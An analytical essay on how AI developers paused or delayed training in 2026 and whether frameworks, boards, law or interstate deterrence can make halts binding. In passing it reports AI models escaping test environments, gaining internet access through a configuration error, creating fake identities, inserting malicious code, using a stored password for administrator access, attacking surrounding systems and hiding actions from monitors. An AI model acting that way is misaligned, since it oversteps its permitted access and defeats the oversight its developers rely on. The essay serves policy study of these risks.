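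OpenAI immediately stopped using its most capable models for jobs in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then went through the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

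OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused parts of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). However, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that by 20 July the company had already suspended staff access to a model trained for long tasks, after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

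No published threshold required OpenAI to halt development after the break-in. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made a halt depend on what a model can do. If information suggested that safeguards didn't work, OpenAI promised only to check that information and review whether they were sufficient.

Developers may find incidents more persuasive than test results. They can debate for months whether a test shows real danger, but they can't easily dismiss a break-in as hypothetical, especially when the victim is another company. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident changed how AI companies thought about scaling safely. There were other warnings too. Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had escaped from test environments, and the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts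 to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

A frontier safety framework could name such incidents as triggers for a halt. They would be easier to recognise than most capability thresholds, but a halt would come only after a model had done some harm, and the first serious incident could be a catastrophe. A developer that must halt after every incident would also have a reason not to look for them.

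OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the pause and the new security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Outsiders can't check these claims. They had never seen a schedule for the largest training run, so they couldn't tell how late it started.

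The monitoring includes a small halting rule. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Unresolved doubt therefore leads to a pause, whereas a developer would prefer to continue if the decision were about a whole model. The rule is more believable than a promise to stop all development, because a developer loses little by pausing one job.

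Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, took a different line at first, saying on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But at the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The two companies had stopped different things without a common plan. OpenAI's Pachocki told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such decisions between companies and countries.

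### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra wasn't involved in the break-in. OpenAI's concern was what the model might be able to do. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

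OpenAI promised that if a model reached this level, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The promise was still in force in the summer of 2026. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet these requirements, while other work continued. As of 18 August, some training and testing of Astra met the new standard, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting.

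OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the Astra model was Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it also tested the model on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it found a way to take over a computer when the user opened a web file in a well-defended browser.

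The same post said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI began the release on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers got access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity.

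Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version of the framework, summed up the response to a Critical capability as "do not train further", and ideally roll the model back to an earlier version or even delete the model. By that standard OpenAI fell short, because it kept training a model that it thought might be Critical.

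In OpenAI's defence, it hadn't yet concluded in August that Astra had reached the threshold, and it had promised to halt only until it had "specified" adequate safeguards. If the controls it listed on 7 August were adequate, the halt could end as soon as OpenAI wrote them down. That is a fair reading, but it means the promise restrains a developer very little, because the developer writes the standard and can choose one that much of its current work already meets.

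The framework also contains a milder rule that requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its conduct in August fits this rule much better than it fits a promise to halt.

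OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to revise its framework before any model became Critical, but it declared Astra Critical before doing so. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, nearly four weeks after the Astra declaration, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify the safety documentation a developer should need before continuing a frontier training run.

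*Path to Astra* says the safeguards must prevent malicious users from developing serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain the model's own unauthorised actions. But it doesn't set a pass mark for them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into harmful hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the post doesn't say what rate would have prevented Astra's release.

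OpenAI seems to have reinterpreted its promise to halt development as a policy of continuing whatever met the new requirements. It still took the threshold seriously enough to delay a valuable product and stop work it considered unsafe, and it didn't claim the framework's exception for competition with less careful rivals. Its public language had also softened. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development" as its framework required, and OpenAI's newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, said that "the point is not to stop progress".

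OpenAI declared Astra Critical on the same day that it declared the safeguards sufficient, so it never publicly called the model Critical while admitting that the safeguards were missing. This timing may only reflect how long the tests took. But a developer that controls the dates of both announcements can always avoid a formal breach this way.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on testing what Astra could do, but OpenAI itself decided that the risk was low enough. One of the more reassuring results came from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of test runs, and Astra never did. However, a test modelled on a known incident can't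 show how a model will behave in an unfamiliar one.

The release came 27 days after the first announcement. It is unclear how much of that was delay, because OpenAI hadn't published a release date. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its customers. By 11 September, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had strained its computing power so much, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

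### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's broadest pause followed another incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The company stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

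OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and found ways to communicate with agents they weren't supposed to contact. One flaw, in the widely used data-compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other companies' systems. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

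The 11 days postponed a risk and also gave OpenAI time to find and fix weaknesses, though it's fair to ask why the company hadn't looked for them before training the models.

Outsiders couldn't confirm that the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its products' safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

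OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed about three weeks earlier. Such a delay would be a serious problem for any agreement in which companies stop only while the others do. A rival holding back because OpenAI had stopped could have continued to do so alone for those three weeks.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had made a pledge of this kind by June, but it applied only if every rival slowed down too. OpenAI's pause alone didn't meet that condition, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the pause. OpenAI later complained that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

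That cost may have been smaller than it looks. At a staff meeting earlier in September, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival developers while OpenAI was short of computing power. Chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers, so a company with more demand than it can meet loses less by pausing its training. OpenAI hasn't said whether it moved any chips from training to serving customers.

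The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as one it held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but didn't connect the decision to a capability threshold. The same post described more lasting changes: OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

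Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence of restraint than delaying one that hasn't been built, because the company has already paid for it and could sell it. But OpenAI still had the first Astra to sell, and a model that exceeds its limits might have driven customers away as well as endangered the public.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed training its next model without being prompted by a threshold or an incident. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI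 guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

The company's policy didn't require this. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company did roughly what the promise had described. That supports Karnofsky's view that a company may still choose to pause without a commitment, but outsiders couldn't have counted on this one doing so.

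Sceptics doubt how much really stopped. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date or will see the run begin, so the company is the only source for both. Anthropic also kept releasing products, putting Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on sale on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

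Anthropic's share listing gives reasons both to believe and to doubt its account of the delay. The company had already listed the slower pace as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic presented the same delay as leadership on safety, which looks convenient but doesn't show that the claim is false.

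Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, because funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the stock that day. Investors also already knew about the delay from the prospectus, so the price may have reflected it before Amodei's announcement.

Other readers thought the announcement was unlikely to be fake. One argued that if Anthropic were using it as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Another thought the company wouldn't sacrifice trust for so small a gain unless superintelligence were only months away. That exception is the chain-store problem again, since the company would have little reason to protect its reputation if it would soon no longer need it.

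Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the company sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. This time, its closest rival had also lost several weeks and was holding back a model, so Anthropic probably risked less of its position than it would have a year earlier.

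### How much time the delays buy

Even a real delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project estimated, in a post by Lifland, that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone such capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is presumably small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods and use them when the run starts in January, so the model may arrive later but be better than the one they would have started in November.

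The group expects more from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. If Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group's median estimates are that two milestones would arrive later:

- AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later.
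- AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later.

A 14-day rule can achieve more than a six-week pretraining delay because it slows the company again with every new model, while the pretraining delay happens only once. Suppose each new model makes research 10 percent faster than the last. A company that waits 14 days to use one loses 1.4 days of work at the old speed, which takes about 1.3 days to make up at the new speed. After ten models, the company is about 13 days behind.

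The calculation also shows where the rule could fail. The wait doesn't apply if the company decides that a model doesn't advance the frontier, or that a piece of research counts as safety work. Anthropic can also end the experiment. Lifland's group still thinks the experiment is worthwhile, partly because it gives a developer practice in slowing down this way.

The group would prefer that companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build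 it safely. He adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe this, but he doesn't give a capability threshold or any other test that outsiders could apply.

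## Can law or company structure turn a promise to halt into an obligation?

Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in safe AI, which leaves the decision with Anthropic. Company structure can give part of that decision to people who don't profit from the next model, and law can expose a company that breaks its promise to fines, lawsuits or a ban. Most of these measures apply more easily to releasing a model than to training it.

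### Boards and trusts

Anthropic's board can stop anything the company does, including training, so it matters who chooses the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, which makes them outsiders who could enforce a costly promise.

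But the trustees can't order a halt. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. If managers broke a promise to stop, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and training could continue in the meantime.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the whole arrangement as insulating the company from investor pressure. Investors who dislike a halt can't vote out the management, so a halt is safer for managers who want one, but the arrangement doesn't force managers to halt. Each founder also has more than 240 million ordinary shares, including options, worth about $20 billion at the listing price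 of $83, though the founders have pledged to give most of their wealth away.

Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders' control could last a long time. It ends only 450 days after their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

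Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against those of other affected people and the company's public purpose. Directors who weigh all three can lawfully decide to continue development. If they don't weigh them at all, Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over that failure, not people the model endangers. In a listed company, those shareholders must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

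OpenAI's structure gives outsiders a more direct power, at least on paper. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general set out terms under which the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. The terms mention halting releases but not training runs.

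Legal power may not be enough to enforce a halt. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was chief executive again within five days. The board had explained itself badly and hadn't invoked any capability threshold, so this is only indirect evidence about halts. But a board that stopped the company's most valuable model would also need the staff, many of whom own shares, to accept its decision.

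### What investors can sue over

American securities law lets investors recover their losses from a company whose prospectus contains materially false statements, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This makes the prospectus of 26 October 2026 better evidence of Anthropic's pretraining delay than a blog post. In it, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus also disclosed new details of failed safety tests. Four models had reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, and one had used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system.

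The law does much less to enforce promises. A company that sincerely promises to halt and later changes its mind hasn't made a false statement about its plans. Investors can also recover only their losses. Suppose a company promises in its prospectus to halt at a threshold but continues past it, and its shares rise from $83 to $100. The investors have no loss to claim. If the company halts instead and the shares fall to $60, they do have a loss, and they may argue that nobody warned them.

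Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports a further warning that the directors' wider duties may conflict with financial performance. Investors who lose money in a halt will find it hard to claim surprise. So the prospectus probably reduces what Anthropic would lose by halting, but adds almost nothing to what it would lose by breaking a promise to halt.

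A long halt would still be very expensive. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a pause of several months. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic also tells investors that it won't slow frontier development on its own, apart from accepting embedded evaluators.

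### State laws that enforce a developer's own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to turning a frontier safety framework into an obligation. A large developer, defined by its revenue and the computing power it uses in training, must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework has to explain how the developer sets its capability thresholds and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. A developer that departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

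The fine is small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which by Mowshowitz's account was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. At that rate, the company earns $1 million in about eight minutes. A court could find several violations, but fines for even a hundred would total less than a day's revenue.

SB 53 may have more effect by exposing what developers do than by penalizing them. It prohibits materially false statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. A developer that made a threshold vaguer, as Google DeepMind quietly did in 2025, would now have to explain the change. The damage to its reputation might cost it far more than a $1 million penalty, but only if customers or staff cared.

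The law lets developers choose what to promise in their frameworks, so a developer can avoid a breach by promising little or by withdrawing a promise before it applies. It can also keep its strongest promises out of the document that the law covers. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, two months before it dropped the commitment to pause from its better-known scaling policy. A legal penalty for breaking promises gives companies another reason to weaken them.

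Vague wording also protects developers. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. An attorney general who wanted to penalise OpenAI over Astra would face a similar argument about what it meant to have "specified" adequate safeguards.

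New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a legal halt to release that didn't depend on the developer's own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended version takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes Illinois's SB 315 as a transparency law like the other two. He thinks such laws suited a time when the risks were still unclear, and that governments now need binding rules.

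### The European Commission's powers

The European Union can ask a developer to withdraw a model, as well as fine it for breaking its word. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with chemical weapons or loss of control. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission may request safeguards. It may also request that a developer restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

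The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The fine depends on revenue, as Alaga and Schuett advise, but it is based on the previous year's, which matters for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the most it could owe in 2026 is about $138 million, less than a day's revenue by the third quarter. In 2027, the maximum would be at least $1 billion, because Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

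Losing the European market would hurt a developer more than the fine. But a developer that withdrew a model from Europe could still sell it elsewhere and use it to build the next one. The Commission's explicit powers concern models on the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market.

A code of practice that accompanies the Act does cover development. Developers that sign it agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the Commission's AI Office can question them. Outsiders can therefore see some of the developer's reasoning, but the developer makes the first and probably decisive judgement.

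The companies decided on the 2026 halts and delays described earlier without an order from the Commission. OpenAI's August pause on reinforcement learning came within weeks of the Commission's new powers taking effect. Regulators with new powers tend to start with requests for information, so a few months without an order are weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a clearly dangerous model.

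### Would a government carry out its threat?

A government that stops a leading national company harms itself. Anthropic's expected valuation before its listing was about $1.5 trillion, and index funds now hold its shares on behalf of ordinary savers. Google and Amazon own shares in the company, supply it and resell its products. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI disappoints, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue doesn't arrive. A forced halt could cause the same losses. It would also use up the American lead over China, which Mathur says in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* is usually six to twelve months.

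In September 2026, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Earlier that month, according to Axios, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A developer could reasonably conclude that his administration would be reluctant to order a halt.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, didn't change that conclusion. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of these measures requires a company to halt. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Fear of angering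 the President might deter companies from breaking it, but his reaction is hard to predict, and he might be angrier with a company that slowed down.

Amodei has proposed aviation as a model for AI regulation, and in aviation a government did stop a national champion. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying. A second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the number of deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March and kept it grounded for 20 months. A regulator with discretion may be willing to impose a very expensive halt, but this one acted only after a second crash and after foreign regulators had acted.

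### A regulator that may act and one that must

The Commission "may" request that a developer withdraw a model. A law could instead require the regulator to block any model that fails a specified test. Suppose that the government would lose 30 units by stopping a company and expects to lose 20 by letting it continue. A regulator with a free choice lets the company continue. If ignoring a failed test would also lead to a court order and a scandal, adding a loss of 15, the regulator stops the company because letting it continue would now mean a loss of 35.

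By the government's own figures, it would be better off free to choose once the model exists. The duty makes sense for the same reason as a firm rule against building dams on a flood plain. A company has little reason to prepare if it expects the regulator not to act. If it knows it will be stopped, it builds the safeguards in advance, and the government may never have to bear the 30. Someone must also have the right to take an inactive regulator to court, or the duty no longer secures the 15.

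A legislature can suspend even a strict legal duty. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision of American food law, required regulators to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. In 1977, after saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and the public objected. Within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that caused the tumours in rats didn't apply to people.

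Congress was probably right about saccharin, and the rule was too rigid. But legislators would face similar pressure over a popular AI model that had failed a test, and they couldn't wait decades to learn whether the test was right. Still, if the regulator had a duty to act, a company would need legislators to vote publicly to lift the halt, whereas under a discretionary rule it needs only for the regulator to do nothing.

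Licensing has much the same effect but is less dramatic. An airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator has certified its design, so it stays on the ground if the regulator is slow or nervous. A licence for AI models would require the developer to show that its model was safe before release, so the regulator wouldn't need the courage to stop something that millions of people already used. A licence for training would be harder to design, since the regulator would have to judge a model that didn't exist yet.

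### Anthropic's proposals for American law

In 2026, Anthropic and its chief executive proposed three versions of a federal law, which differ considerably in what they would let the government stop.

| | Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | Release | A model, by court order | Release, training and internal use |
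| What would justify it | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas, in light of outside tests | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who would decide | The government | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked | The government, through a defined process |

The four areas in the first version were cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a set amount of computing power. Amodei thought stricter measures might be needed, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

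The October draft became public through a leak, and the details here come from Tech Trenches, a hostile source. The draft's harm figures are nearly the same as those in California's SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophes a developer has to plan for, while the draft used them to set the level of danger at which a judge could intervene. The danger also had to be imminent, which would exclude much of the risk that capability thresholds are meant to address. If a model has a 5 percent chance of helping someone cause a disaster within two years, its expected harm may be enormous, but the Commerce Department would struggle to call the danger imminent.

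The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Critics said this would cancel parts of SB 53, a law that Anthropic had supported. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would change that language. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

Amodei's November version has five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and government control over the pace of the frontier. According to passages that Lifland reproduces, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. These assessments would provide a natural point at which to halt training, which the October draft lacked. Tech Trenches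 notes that the speed limit has no bill text, sponsor or committee.

That speed limit is the 60-to-90-day waiting period described earlier, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. It has an advantage over a capability threshold as a commitment device, because it ends on a known date and the developer's losses from each wait are limited. It also applies to every domestic rival at once, and no one has to prove that the model is dangerous.

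It wouldn't stop training or release, however, and its effect on timing is modest. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the full waiting period would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions. Repeating the earlier 14-day calculation with a 75-day wait gives a similar delay for the first milestone, about a week per model or a little over two months after ten models.

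The estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so developers could avoid the wait by making many small updates unless the law measured improvement from a fixed starting point. Lifland supports the waiting period but would make it longer.

Amodei also wants to preserve ordinary liability, so that a company that complied with the new law could still be sued for harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. In the earlier example with careless rivals, a developer's own work added one percentage point to the risk of losing 1000, so halting avoided an expected loss of 10 but gave up 20. Liability would have to double the possible loss to change the developer's decision, but a court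 can't take more than 1000 if that is everything the company has. Lawsuits should work better against disasters that a company would survive, especially since Anthropic has told investors it may be unable to insure itself against a catastrophic one.

### Capture and arbitrary power

A company that helps write its own regulation may write it to keep competitors out. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion in a share offering can easily afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a waiting period, while a smaller laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with a fraction of the money. This is a fair worry about the testing requirements. Anthropic has promised its legislative proposals "substantial financial backing", and the October draft would have replaced state laws with less demanding rules.

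The accusation fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would slow whichever company had the most capable models, while a laboratory well behind the frontier could use its own new models immediately. Legislators could reduce the burden of testing by basing fees on revenue or having the government pay. They should probably also be suspicious of any provision, such as a ban on stricter state laws, that benefits the company proposing it without making anyone safer.

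The danger of arbitrary power is harder to dismiss. An administration that can block a model can use that power against a company it dislikes, or spare one that has been helpful. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic went to court. The episode also weakens the claim that no government would harm its own leading AI company, since the administration was willing to do so over a political dispute.

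Amodei proposed limiting the power to specific risks and adding protections against favouritism. Even Lifland, who supports giving the government this power, sees many huge problems with it.

Some of the remedies for arbitrary power would also make the threat to halt more credible. A regulator that must act on a published test has less room to punish its enemies or excuse its friends. Review by a judge would help prevent such punishment, provided the law allowed a temporary halt while the court considered the case. Otherwise, a developer could finish training the model before the hearing ended.

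## Could states hold one another to a halt?

American law couldn't stop a developer in Hangzhou from training a model. For a halt to cover both the United States and China, each government would have to restrain its own developers and believe that the other was doing the same. Governments could try to achieve this by threatening to sabotage a rival that crossed the threshold, or by agreeing on limits and ways to check that the other side was keeping to them.

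### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. Those rivals couldn't trust a promise to hold back, and would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. So they would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that nuclear powers threaten.

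Sabotage under MAIM would come before the rival succeeded, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. This makes the threat of sabotage easier to believe, because carrying it out could protect the state that made it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares such sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

"Superintelligence Strategy" emphasises one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Other states would respond first with covert interference, and could escalate to open attacks on the project and eventually to wider hostilities. The state running the project would have several chances to back down, and nobody would have to believe that a state would start a war over the first warning sign.

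### MIRI's objections

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence:

- The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
- The state making the threat can see when the rival crosses it.
- It can explain clearly where the line is.
- It has the means to carry out the threat.
- It has the will to do so.
- The rival would lose more from the response than it would gain.
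- The rival takes gains and losses into account.

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't oppose such threats in principle. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium on AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But MIRI thinks MAIM fails several of these conditions, starting with the red line.

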